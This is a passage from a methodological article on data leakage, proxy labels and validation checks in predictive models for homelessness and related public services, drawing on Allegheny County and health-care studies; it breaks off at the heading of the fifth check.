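Most of the dates they list are for events, such as an enrolment or a hearing, rather than for data entry, so a delay in entering records could still cause leakage. Their live test had no access to later records, so its 22 correct selections are good evidence against a large leak, though a single list of 100 people can't rule out a small one.

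Back-dated entries are more dangerous, because the outcome itself can create them. Suppose the prediction date is 1 January, and a man enters a shelter on 10 January and tells his caseworker that he lost his flat on 20 December. If the caseworker enters 20 December as the start of the episode, the man appears to have been homeless 12 days before the prediction date. Another man who lost his flat on the same day but never contacted a service has no episode on record. Whether a man has a value of 12 days therefore depends partly on whether he used a service after 1 January.

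An episode that is still open on the prediction date has a start date but no end date yet. Suppose a stay runs from 1 November 2021 to 15 March 2022. On 1 January, the county knows that the person has been in a shelter for 61 days. In a later download, the same stay is 134 days long, which is possible only if the person stayed well into the label period. Vajiac and colleagues treat the start and end of hospital and mental health stays as separate pieces of information, each known from the date it happens.

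Rules for joining stays into episodes can also leak future information. Suppose two people leave a shelter on 20 December, and only one of them returns, on 10 January. Nobody could have told them apart on 1 January. The 30-day rule used in Calgary joins the returning person's stays into one continuous episode. If the analyst applies it to the full download, that person is still in an episode on 1 January, while the other is 12 days past the end of one.

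To avoid this, the analyst has to remove all records after the prediction date before building episodes. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which sets out a protocol for predicting student outcomes from course logs, requires records from every data source to be cut at the prediction date before they are joined and features are calculated.

### Choosing people with hindsight

An analyst can calculate every feature correctly and still leak future information by choosing the wrong people for the training set. Ghani and colleagues give the example of a training set limited to people who received a social service in the following three months.

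An analyst can easily make a similar mistake with a shelter's client list. Suppose the analyst downloads the list in 2023 and calculates each client's days since the last episode as of January 2019. Everyone on the list has used the shelter, so anyone with no stay before January 2019 must have had their first stay between then and 2023. The code for "never" therefore becomes a sign of future shelter use, although in live use most people with that code will never enter a shelter.

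The Allegheny cohort doesn't have this problem because the researchers selected people from eviction records available on the prediction date. A shelter system can avoid the problem by including each person only from their first recorded visit.

### When the label includes the past

Even without leakage, a model can look better than it is if part of the label period has already passed by the prediction date. VanBerlo, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness*, trained a neural network on about four years of shelter records for 6,521 people in London, Canada, to predict who would be chronically homeless six months later.

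They defined chronic homelessness as at least 180 shelter stays in the most recent 365.25 days, counting at most one stay per day. The label applies this definition six months after the prediction date, so the year it covers runs from about six months before the prediction date to about six months after it.

The inputs include the number of shelter stays in each of the last six 30-day periods. These periods cover almost exactly the half of the label year that has already passed, so the inputs contain part of the total the model has to predict. The table shows how many more stays a person needs to reach 180, assuming about 183 days remain.

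| Stays already counted on the prediction date | Further stays needed | Share of remaining days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 98% |
| 60 | 120 | 66% |
| 90 | 90 | 49% |
| 150 | 30 | 16% |
| 180 | 0 | 0% |

A person who has stayed in a shelter every night for the past six months will have a label of 1 even if they move into a home the next day. A person with no stays in that time would have to use a shelter on nearly every remaining day to get the same label. The model can rule out almost everyone with no recent stays, which makes it easy to get a high AUC.

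The network reached a recall of 92.1%, a precision of 65.1% and an AUC of 0.976. Logistic regression and a random forest trained on the same features had higher AUCs, of 0.989 and 0.991. The most prominent feature in VanBerlo and colleagues' explanation of the network was the number of stays in the latest 30 days, as one would expect from the definition of the label. A simpler network that used only running totals and other fixed features, without the six recent periods, had a precision of 36.3%. The comparison is inexact because the simpler network also used a different data set and testing method.

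None of this is leakage by Kaufman and colleagues' definition, because the city knows about past stays on the prediction date. The model can therefore use them in live operation and should keep its accuracy. The problem is in interpreting the results. VanBerlo and colleagues describe a false negative as a client who becomes chronically homeless in the next six months, but many of the people with a label of 1 may already have been chronically homeless on the prediction date. Their performance tables do not separate people who were already chronically homeless from those who became so afterward, so the tables don't show how well the model identifies people in time for prevention.

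A city could solve this by scoring only people who are not yet chronically homeless, or by reporting results for that group separately. It could also define the label by the number of shelter stays after the prediction date. Any of these changes would probably lower the AUC but make it more informative.

### How the Allegheny study avoids overlap

The Allegheny label counts only contact after the prediction date, but this alone doesn't fully separate the label from the recency feature. A tenant who is in a shelter on the prediction date and stays another night would count as a new case of homelessness. Their recency would be zero and their label 1, both because of the same stay.

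The four-month exclusion prevents this by removing tenants who are using homelessness services on the prediction date or who started or stopped using them in the previous four months. It also removes tenants who enrolled in a rehousing programme during those months but had not yet moved in. Only homeless people can enrol, so these tenants are still homeless even without a current shelter stay.

Any later contact by the remaining tenants therefore starts a new episode under either a 14-day or a 30-day rule, so predicting that a current stay will continue can't raise the model's score.

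Because of the exclusions, the model never scores a tenant who left a shelter six weeks ago and has a new eviction case, even though that tenant may be at very high risk. The results also apply only to people who have been out of the homelessness system for at least four months, so a county that dropped the exclusions in live use could not rely on the published precision.

Late entries can also affect how these rules work. If staff have not entered a tenant's December stay by 1 January, the live system will include that tenant, but an analyst who reconstructs the cohort a year later will exclude them. The historical test and the live list would then cover slightly different people.

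### Record dates and the length of follow-up

A record's date can also reveal part of the label when an analyst combines many years of data. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this administrative-cutoff leakage in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*. They studied survival models, which predict the time until an event and can use data from people whose follow-up ends before the event happens.

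Suppose a data set ends in January 2026 and the task is to predict an event within five years. A record from January 2018 has eight years of follow-up, so it shows whether the event happened within five years. A record from January 2024 has only two years of follow-up, so it can show that the event happened in that time, but not that five years passed without one.

The five-year AUC compares people who had the event with people known to have gone five years without it. People with recent records can therefore enter the comparison only if they had the event. A model that scores recent records higher will have a good AUC even if it has learned nothing about anyone's risk.

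For this to happen, the model must be able to infer a record's date from its inputs. A recency feature makes that easier. Allegheny County's records start in January 2012, so a person whose last episode was 3,000 days ago must have a prediction date of March 2020 or later. Lifetime counts of stays and services can also help indicate the date, because they tend to grow as the records cover more years.

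Xu and colleagues propose four diagnostics:

1. Train a separate model to predict the record's date from the features. If it succeeds, the risk model could learn the date too.
2. Calculate the share of records that are too recent for full follow-up. For a period of n years and data that end on date τ, this is the number of records dated after τ − n divided by the total number of records.
3. Use the date itself as the risk score, with later records ranked higher, and calculate the AUC. A result well above 0.5 shows how much apparent accuracy the date alone can produce.
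4. Compare pairs of people with the same recorded outcome and similar lengths of follow-up. If the model ignores dates, the later record should have the higher score about half the time.

A high result on the fourth diagnostic is a warning sign rather than proof, because the real risk may also have risen over time. The researchers therefore made rising risk one of three scenarios in a simulation of 10,000 records from 2018 to 2025. In the other two, no feature was related to the event, so the correct AUC was 0.5. About 57% of the records were too recent for five years of follow-up. The table gives the five-year AUC of one of their survival models under different remedies.

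| Remedy | Follow-up ends on the same date for everyone | Recent non-events also less well documented | Risk really rises over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.814 |
| Reweight the records | 0.704 | 0.779 | 0.787 |
| Extend the follow-up | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.581 |
| Drop recent records | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.532 |

Without correction, the model appeared to predict a completely unpredictable event. Reweighting hardly helped because it cannot supply the missing five-year outcomes. Extending the follow-up removed almost all of the false accuracy in the first two scenarios. Dropping recent records worked fully only in the first scenario, because later records in the second still had shorter documented follow-up.

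The results also depended on the model and metric. In the first scenario, a Cox model, a standard type of survival regression, had an AUC of 0.453, so it did not falsely appear to predict the outcome. In the second, its AUC was 0.820. Harrell's C-index, which measures how often people with earlier events get higher scores, was near 0.5 in the first scenario and about 0.61 in the second.

The researchers then studied the problem in 25,511 breast screening exams from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020. The original outcome data also ended in August 2020. They trained one model on these outcomes and another on the same images with follow-up extended to August 2025. A separate model predicted an exam's year from the image with an AUC of 0.83.

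| Prediction period | Too recent, original data | Date-only AUC, original | Model AUC, original | Date-only AUC, extended | Model AUC, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 years | 56% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 73% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 86% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

In the original data, ranking exams by date was more accurate than the image-based model. With longer follow-up, the model's five-year AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.68, halving its apparent advantage over guessing. In matched pairs, the original model gave the later exam the higher score 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 49% for the new model.

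For an n-year prediction, Xu and colleagues recommend at least n years of possible follow-up after the latest input date. The Allegheny study meets this standard because each training example has a full 12-month label period that ends by the prediction date.

A county that ignores the rule might get the opposite error from the one in the mammography data. Service records rarely confirm that a person stayed housed, so analysts usually assign a label of 0 to anyone with no recorded contact. If the newest records have only six months of follow-up, roughly half of the people who will become homeless within the year get the wrong label. The model would then learn to associate lower risk with recent records and with features common in them, such as very long gaps since the last episode.

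### How common and how large leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update, in May 2024. They write in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that a total of about 650 is probably "a vast underestimate", because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled.

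The count covers every type of leakage, including many errors that don't involve dates. The most common problems include failing to separate training data from test data and using both to select features. Only four of the 41 reviews on the list mention temporal leakage. One of them, on predicting legal decisions, found problems in 156 of 171 papers. None of the reviews covers homelessness or other social-service models, so the list doesn't show how common leakage is in those models.

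Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected four papers on predicting civil war that had reported better results from complex models than from logistic regression. After the corrections, the complex models were not substantially better. Leakage can therefore change how models rank against each other, as well as how well each one appears to perform.

Roth compared the size of different leaks by adding them deliberately to 2,047 data sets and measuring the change in AUC.

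| Type of leakage | Typical increase in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling or similar preparation using training and test data together | 0.005 or less |
| Choosing models, settings or random seeds by their test results | 0.013 to 0.045 |
| Copies of the same records in training and test data | 0.001 to 0.073 |
| Random test splits on data with real changes over time | 0.023 |

The first type gets a lot of attention in textbooks but made almost no difference. The last figure measures the benefit of ignoring the order of dates, which temporal validation prevents. It is an average over only 14 data sets, and the effect was positive in 57% of them.

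None of the listed experiments adds a feature that contains future information, so the comparison can't show how much a miscounted recency feature would inflate a model's results. The inflation would depend mainly on how much of the label period the count includes.

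## When service records stand in for need

A model can predict the wrong thing even if the analyst counts every date correctly and leaves out everything the agency learned later. If the label is use of a service and the most important feature is recent use of the same service, the model may partly be predicting who contacts the system.

### Need and the chance of a record

A person gets a label of 1 only if they become homeless and a service records it. For people with the same features x,

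P(label = 1 | x) = P(need | x) × P(record | need, x)

Need here means becoming homeless during the label period, and the formula holds only if nobody gets a label of 1 without being homeless. A recency feature can predict either part of the product. Someone who left a shelter last year may still have the low income or illness that led them there, which raises their chance of becoming homeless again. They also know where the shelter is and how to get a bed, which raises the chance of a record if they do lose their home.

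The agency sees only the product. In the two made-up counties below, recent shelter use predicts need in County A but only the chance of a record in County B.

| | County A, recent shelter users | County A, everyone else | County B, recent shelter users | County B, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become homeless | 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Use a shelter if homeless | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
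| Have a label of 1 | 16% | 4% | 16% | 4% |

With the same mix of people, both counties would get the same model, importance scores and precision. But in County B, the model's list would reach only as many people who become homeless as a random draw would. Testing on later dates would not reveal this, because the later labels come from the same shelters.

The recency feature also comes from service records, so a person's tendency to use services can affect both the feature and the label. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of becoming homeless each year, whatever happened the year before. Half of them go to a shelter 90% of the times they are homeless, and the other half go 10% of the times. Among people with a shelter stay on record last year, 90% are in the half that usually goes to shelters, and 8.2% of the group will have another stay this year, compared with 4.8% of people with no stay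 on record. Past use predicts future use here, although it contains no information about who will become homeless.

### How much of Allegheny County's pattern this could explain

Vajiac and colleagues write that their labels are probably biased, because some people who become homeless never use a homelessness service. But they say that the large majority of homeless people in Allegheny County do use one at some point, particularly in winter, and that a 12-month label period always includes a winter. On the day of the county's most recent count, 83% of the homeless people workers found were staying in shelters.

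Vajiac and colleagues think the problem is worse in warmer places. They suspect label bias in an earlier model for Los Angeles County because few homeless people there use county services. That model had a precision of 29%, and its important predictors included repeated and recent contact with government agencies.

The January 2019 cohort allows a rough estimate of how much unrecorded homelessness would explain the pattern in Allegheny County. The recorded risk was 11% for tenants with past homelessness and 1.2% for the rest. Suppose services recorded every tenant with past homelessness who became homeless again, but only some of the other tenants who became homeless.

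| Share of newly homeless tenants whom services record | Newly homeless tenants, including those not recorded | Risk for tenants with no history | How many times higher the risk is with a history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44 | 1.2% | 9 |
| 83% | 53 | 1.4% | 8 |
| 50% | 88 | 2.3% | 5 |
| 25% | 176 | 4.6% | 2 |
| 11% | 400 | 11% | 1 |

Services would have to miss about nine in ten newly homeless tenants for past homelessness to be no guide to need, which is very hard to reconcile with the county's one-day count. But that count also misses people, because workers can't easily find those staying with relatives, and newly evicted tenants may well try relatives before a shelter. If services miss half of newly homeless tenants, past homelessness is still a strong predictor, but its advantage is about half what the records suggest.

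### People with no history on record

On average, Vajiac and colleagues' random forest found 55% of the people who became homeless again but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, who make up about half of all cases. At those rates, its list for January 2019 would have included about 14 of the 26 people who became homeless again and 2 of the 44 who became homeless for the first time. Drawing 100 names at random from the cohort would be expected to find 1 of the 44, so the model does only slightly better than chance for tenants with no homelessness on record.

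Both recall figures count only people who reached a homelessness service, so hidden homelessness did not directly cause this gap. Many tenants who lost their homes without reaching a service probably have no past service use either, so the model would be likely to miss them too. The "first-time" group also includes people whose earlier homelessness was never recorded.

The county's existing process reaches different people than the model would. In the September 2021 cohort, over 70% of the tenants who applied for rental assistance and over 80% of those who received it had no past homelessness. If the county replaced its waiting list with the model's list, it would shift money from people with no past homelessness to people who had been homeless before. Vajiac and colleagues were exploring separate models for the two groups and additional sources of data. Separate models would keep past homelessness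 from outweighing other signs of risk, but they would still learn only from people who reached a service.

### How a shelter record comes about

How likely a homeless person is to have a service record depends on staff, buildings and spare beds as well as on the person. Moon, Saxena and colleagues studied how this works in Toronto in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025). Over three months, they interviewed 31 staff and observed 21 for about 60 hours at a call centre, a street outreach team and several shelters.

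A label based on shelter stays depends partly on the supply of beds. A person who wants a shelter bed in Toronto usually phones the call centre, where a worker looks for a suitable one, since some beds are reserved for groups such as women or people with accessibility needs. Often there is none, and the worker asks the caller to try again in a few hours. Someone who gives up after two calls is just as homeless as someone who gets a bed on the third, but only the person who got a bed has a shelter stay on record. If a city closed a shelter, its recorded homelessness could fall even as the real number rose.

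Past contact can also make a new record less likely. Moon and colleagues describe deep mistrust among homeless people who have experienced disrespect or unsafe conditions in the system. A recent shelter stay could give them a reason to sleep outside next time. Recent contact may therefore raise the chance of a new record for some people and lower it for others.

Records also vary in how accurate and complete they are. In one case, a client arrived at a shelter straight from hospital, weak and struggling with the stairs, but told staff that they had no medical problems. Out of respect for the client, the staff recorded that answer and left a housing worker to ask again later. When workers forgot to ask a question, some went back to the client, while others recorded that the client had not answered. One shelter kept its detailed notes in its own software and entered less in the city's database.

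Staff are supposed to update a client's record as the client comes to trust them, which can take months. People who stay longer therefore tend to have fuller records. A model might learn that a recorded health problem predicts more shelter use, even though the record partly reflects how long the person has already been in shelters.

Moon and colleagues conclude that predictive models built on such data have limited validity, and they favour continuing conversations about what each person needs. Their observations explain how errors arise but not how common they are. They did not interview homeless people, and Toronto's rules on data sharing differ from those elsewhere. An analyst in another city would need to find out how staff there create records before deciding how much the problem matters.

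### The same problem in hospital records

Health researchers have measured the effect more directly, because they can often compare a patient's use of care with a separate measure of illness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, point out that health data measure both the outcome and the inputs imperfectly, so a model can reproduce or even magnify existing errors. For instance, a stroke enters the records only if the patient gets to a doctor and the doctor recognises it. A model trained on recorded strokes could then give high scores to people who use a lot of health care, whatever their real risk of a stroke.

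Sicker patients tend to have more data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. The sickest group they compared had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data therefore gets an unusually sick sample.

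Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how much a model can learn from the timing of care alone. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 types of laboratory test. For each type of test, they picked one test per patient at random from a single year, then predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after that year ended. One set of models used only the test's result. Another set used only information about when the doctor ordered the test, including the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type, if there was one.

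The timing of a test predicted survival more accurately than its result did for 118 of the 174 types of test compared. For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count less than a day after their previous count were less likely to survive than patients with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

| White blood cell count | Time since the previous count | Survived |
|---|---|---|
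| Normal | Less than 1 day | 78.9% |
| Abnormally high | At least 1 year | 95.3% |
| Abnormally low | At least 1 year | 97.4% |

Doctors rarely repeat the test within a day unless they are worried about the patient. The time since the last test therefore reflects a doctor's judgement, which in these hospitals was often more informative than the test result.

This is the closest parallel to days since the last homelessness episode, and it partly supports using that feature. The hospitals identified deaths mainly from a national death file, so patients didn't have to return to the hospital for their deaths to count. Recent contact did predict the outcome that mattered. But it can do so only while doctors keep the same habits. If a hospital began testing every inpatient twice a day, a short gap between tests would no longer mean that a doctor was worried.

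### When the label is the cost of care

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest demonstration of harm from a proxy label. It examines a commercial risk score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme offering extra help with complex health needs. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. The score's label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, and its inputs did not include race.

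The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, where automatic selection starts, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

Cost is like the label in a homelessness model because it is roughly a patient's illness multiplied by how much care they receive for it. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates Black patients' illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including trouble getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination. A simulation replaced healthier White patients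 above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same patients with different labels and tested them on the third of the data they had held back. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was somewhat less accurate at predicting cost, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. Changing the label affected the share of Black patients more than doctors' enrollment decisions did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that used only the original score.

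Obermeyer and colleagues could find this bias only because they had laboratory results and diagnoses as well as costs. A homelessness agency rarely has an equivalent measure of need, such as a survey that asks a random sample of tenants where they slept last month. An agency that checks its model only against shelter records would miss this kind of bias, as would a hospital that checks its cost predictions only against costs.

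Child-welfare agencies would have the same problem if they used past referrals to predict new ones. A referral records that somebody reported a concern about a child, not that the child came to harm. A family that regularly sees caseworkers, teachers and nurses has more people who might make a report, so past referrals could predict new ones even if all the homes were equally safe. Models for other services can also use referrals. The first version of the Allegheny Housing Assessment could draw on 69 features based on child-welfare history, and those it used included counts of referrals that the county had screened out.

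### Why Allegheny County first left homelessness out of its housing score

The Allegheny Housing Assessment helps county staff decide which homeless people get longer-term housing. Its developers explained the original design in the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020). In 2019, more than 2,000 eligible households had an assessment, but only about 800 places became available.

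The developers wanted to predict chronic homelessness but could observe only later contact with services. About 85% of the people who did not get longer-term housing had no further contact with the helpline, shelters or street outreach in the next 12 months. The Centre describes these people as appearing to "self-resolve". Some will have found a home, but others may have moved away, died or slept where no outreach worker visited.

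The developers nevertheless tried three labels based on repeated or later service contact. The resulting models had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.72. As a check, they compared death rates, which don't depend on whether someone uses a shelter. They expected people with the greatest need to be more likely to die, but the 10% with the highest predicted homelessness had death rates of 0.58 to 0.96 times those of everyone else.

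The developers took this as a sign that people recorded as homeless for a long time are not the ones at greatest risk of real homelessness. The evidence is weak. The range of uncertainty was 0.23 to 1.42 for the two lower ratios and 0.47 to 1.98 for the highest, so death rates could have been higher in the high-risk groups. People also have to stay alive to keep using shelters, which lowers the death rate among those with many contacts. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* identifies a similar survival bias in hospital data, where patients who live longer contribute more test results. Even a precise result would have been only an indirect test, because the risk of dying is not the same as the risk of being homeless.

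The Centre chose instead to predict three kinds of harm: a mental health hospital stay, frequent emergency room visits and a jail booking. People in the top tenth for these risks had death rates about 1.8 to 2.6 times those of everyone else. The developers dropped a fourth label, drug or alcohol treatment, partly because getting treatment can be a good sign. They also acknowledged that the remaining labels depend on access. Someone without transport may go to the emergency room less often than a healthier person with a car.

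The original design included a safeguard for people with little history. If the county had created a person's file less than 90 days earlier, staff used a separate score based on an interview. The developers expected this to apply to fewer than 10% of cases. The interview score was less accurate, but the county did not have to treat a nearly empty file as evidence of low risk.

### The 2026 update

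Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes a new version that adds homelessness to the score. The label is any shelter use or contact with street outreach in the 12 months after the assessment. It makes up half of the new score, and the three older outcomes make up a sixth each. The county had found that the old score barely predicted later homelessness, with an AUC of 0.54. When one person later had shelter or outreach contact and another did not, the first had the higher score only about 54% of the time.

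The training data covered 18,008 assessments of 13,942 people from January 2016 to June 2024. Since 2020, the county had used the score to decide who got housing. People with high scores were more likely to get a home and therefore less likely to return to a shelter. A model trained on everyone, including the people who got housing, could learn from their good outcomes that a serious risk factor protects people.

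The county therefore trained the new models only on people who did not get housing through the programmes, so each prediction estimates a person's risk if they get no housing. But this excludes many of the people at highest risk, so the training group no longer resembles the people the county has to score.

Weighting corrects for this. The county first trained a separate model to predict each applicant's chance, p, of getting housing. Its features included the applicant's score on the earlier assessment, whether they were chronically homeless and which caseworker they had. Applicants who were likely to get housing but did not then received more weight in training. The standard weight for such a person is

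weight = 1 / (1 − p)

Suppose ten applicants have the same features and each has an 80% chance of getting housing. Eight get it and two don't. Each of the two has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, so together they represent all ten. An applicant with a 10% chance who gets no housing has a weight of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1.

This works only if the two resemble the other eight in every way that affects their risk. If caseworkers give the last place to whoever seems to be in the worst shape, and the data don't record the reason, the two who miss out will be better off than the eight who got housing, and the model will underestimate the risk. There also have to be enough people without housing to train the model on. Among the tenth of applicants with the highest predicted chance of getting housing, 56% got it, so the county had plenty of comparable people without it.

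The weights adjust for who got housing, but not for who appears in the homelessness records. Adjusting for who appears would require each homeless person's chance of using a shelter or meeting an outreach worker, which the county cannot estimate because its records omit homeless people who do neither.

| Outcome within 12 months | Share of applicants | AUC, old score | AUC, new score | Precision for scores of 8 to 10, old | Precision for scores of 8 to 10, new |
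|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness service contact | 31.6% | 0.54 | 0.68 | 41% | 56% |
| Mental health stay in hospital | 12.1% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 15% | 17% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 23.9% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 34% | 34% |
| Jail booking | 15.6% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 28% | 28% |

The new score is far better at predicting contact with homelessness services and about as good as before at predicting the other outcomes. Some improvement was inevitable, because the county trained half of the score on the same label it used for the test. The gain could come from better identifying people who will be homeless, homeless people who use shelters, or both. Death rates don't help distinguish these explanations, since 4.5% of people who scored high on the old version died, compared with 4.4% on the new one.

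The old AUC of 0.54 is similarly ambiguous. The Department of Human Services concludes that the old score did not effectively prioritise the people at highest risk of homelessness. But people with severe mental illness or frequent arrests might be less likely to go to a shelter when homeless, and people in jail or hospital cannot use one. A score built on those outcomes could then look worse at predicting homelessness than it was.

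The county also tried the new score on assessments from March to May 2025. Health insurance claims take months to arrive, so the county checked only jail bookings and homelessness service contact, and only for the first two weeks.

| Outcome within two weeks | All applicants | Score of 10, old version | Score of 10, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness service contact | 8.3% | 15.2% | 19.0% |
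| Jail booking | 1.4% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The new version did better on both, and its results were no worse than in the training data. This is good evidence that the score works on new applicants, but two weeks is a short time for homelessness. Applicants are already homeless when they are assessed, and the published label does not exclude a shelter stay already under way, so part of the result could come from people who stayed where they were. For this reason, the developers of the first version ignored the first 60 days for two of their trial labels.

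The new label also changes who gets housing. In the county's data, 38% of men and 26% of women had contact with a shelter or outreach worker within a year. Among single people with a score of 10, the share of women fell from 30% to 23%. Among families with a score of 7 or more, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. That 12-point drop seems substantial for the families involved, though the county describes the update as not substantially shifting the allocation of resources. Men may really be more likely to remain homeless, but women may also be more likely to stay with friends or go back to a violent partner. Those women would need housing just as much but would not appear in shelter records.

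## Checks to run before trusting the model

A model can do very well in testing even if it uses future information or predicts who turns up at a shelter instead of who loses a home, so an agency has to check more than accuracy. The nine checks below start with the data because accuracy figures mean little if a feature contains records from after the prediction date. The last check takes a year, so it is worth starting as soon as the model passes the first two.

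### 1. Trace each feature to its latest record

The LEAP protocol in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* includes a simple automatic check. While the program calculates a group of features for one person, it notes the date of every record it reads. The latest of those dates is the provenance time:

provenance time = latest date among all records read for this person and this group of features

The program stops if any provenance time is later than the prediction date. In the earlier example, where the prediction date was 1 January 2022, the shelter entry on 1 June would have stopped the run before training began.

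The researchers also tested their safeguards by turning them off. They predicted the results of 32,593 Open University course enrolments from the first seven days of activity. With the safeguards on, a random forest had an AUC of 0.715. Including later records raised the AUC to 0.967, and including only later assessments raised it to 0.962. A county can run the same experiment by building a deliberately wrong version of the days column. If the real model's results resemble those from the wrong version, the analyst should recheck the code.

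Records that staff enter late will still pass this check if they carry the date of the event. Some fields, like the overwritten ages in Allegheny County, have no date. LEAP excludes such fields unless the analyst states an assumption about when the information became available. Its developers had data on when a student submitted an assignment but not on when the mark came back, so they assumed the mark was known on the day of submission.

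The dates also have to be exact. In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), an AI agent wrote database features for a prediction task, and the researchers then reviewed its work for leaks. They found two features that summarised outcomes by week, so the summary used for a midweek prediction could include outcomes from later that week. Catching this requires checking the date of each underlying record rather than only the week number.

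### 2. Rebuild the features from saved copies

The analyst calculates every feature twice for the same prediction date, once from a copy of the database saved on that date and once from the current database with later records removed. Any difference comes from data the agency entered, corrected or overwrote after that date.

Some differences are harmless, since staff routinely fix misspelled names and wrong dates. To find the harmful ones, analysts can compare people who later had the outcome with people who did not. If the days column differs for 3% of both groups in the January 2019 cohort, the corrections are unrelated to homelessness. If it differs for 14 of the 70 tenants who became homeless (20%) and for 79 of the other 3,966 (2%), later service contact is probably changing the record.

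There is no good substitute for a saved copy of the data as it stood on the prediction date. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (Upendra, Dorais and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaufman and colleagues' example of a sales model that used archived company websites. Some pages mentioned products the companies had bought only after the prediction date, and filtering by date could not remove these mentions where no earlier version of the page survived.

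An agency with no saved copies can start saving one each month. It won't have 12-month labels for over a year, but within a few weeks it can measure how many records arrive late and by how many days. A perfect match between the two versions shows only that the information was available in time, not that shelter use is a good measure of homelessness.

### 3. Test on later dates and widen the gap

Temporal validation, described earlier, is the minimum check. The analyst should then repeat the test with a wider gap between the last record the model may use and the start of the label period. The people and their labels stay the same, and the analyst removes only the latest one, three or six months of records.

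How fast accuracy should fall as the analyst moves the limit on records back depends on why the feature works. If people have different risks that never change, as in the two-group example, accuracy should hardly fall, because a history that ends in July indicates someone's group as well as one of equal length that ends in December. If people's circumstances change, accuracy should fall gradually. A sharp drop at the first step, then little change, suggests that the latest records contain part of the outcome. With the accidental extra month of records described earlier, precision at 100 could drop from 26% to 20% when the analyst first moves the limit back by a month.

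In Allegheny County, nobody in the cohort used a homelessness service in the four months before the prediction date. Running this test by removing those four months of records therefore can't change the one-column ranking by last homelessness service, provided the analyst keeps the same cohort. If the ranking does change, the column contains data it shouldn't.

For other features, a sudden change isn't proof of a leak. With LEAP's safeguards on, the best AUC for the Open University students rose from 0.740 on day 14 to 0.785 on day 21, by far the largest weekly gain the researchers found. When an agency's model shows a sudden change, the analyst has to find out what the agency began to record at that point.

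The test should also match how the agency will use the model. A county that plans to retrain every month should retrain at each test date, but one that plans to use the same model for years should test it without retraining. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a 2022 US health survey and applied them unchanged to 430,755 people who answered in 2023. The AUCs changed by no more than 0.002.

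Stable performance on later data suggests that the model holds up over time, but it doesn't rule out leakage. If a database overwrites the same field every year, the leak will be in the later test data too. Undated fields will also remain after the analyst imposes a time gap, because they have no date to filter on.

### 4. Rank people by recency alone

This check takes a few lines of code. The analyst sorts people by the date of their last episode, takes the top k and compares the precision with the full model's and with the base rate. In Allegheny County, the averages were 0.15 for recency alone, 0.20 for the best models and 0.02 for a random draw. The share of the gain over a random draw that one column can supply is

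(0.15 − 0.02) / (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.72

The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be between about 67% and 78%. The same calculation gives 75% for recall, and 79% among people who became homeless without having applied for or received rental assistance.

The other 28% seems to be real. Vajiac and colleagues report that the random forest and logistic regression beat the one-column ranking on every test date outside the eviction moratorium.

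If recency alone comes close to the highest possible precision, which was 70% in the January 2019 cohort, the analyst should assume a leak until proven otherwise. If it barely beats a random draw but still ranks first in the importance chart, the chart is probably wrong, perhaps because the importance score favours features with many values. Allegheny's result lies between these extremes, which is where a sound predictor would fall, but so would a feature that only predicts who uses shelters, because the check uses the same shelter records as the label.

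### 5. Retrain without recency, then without any service history

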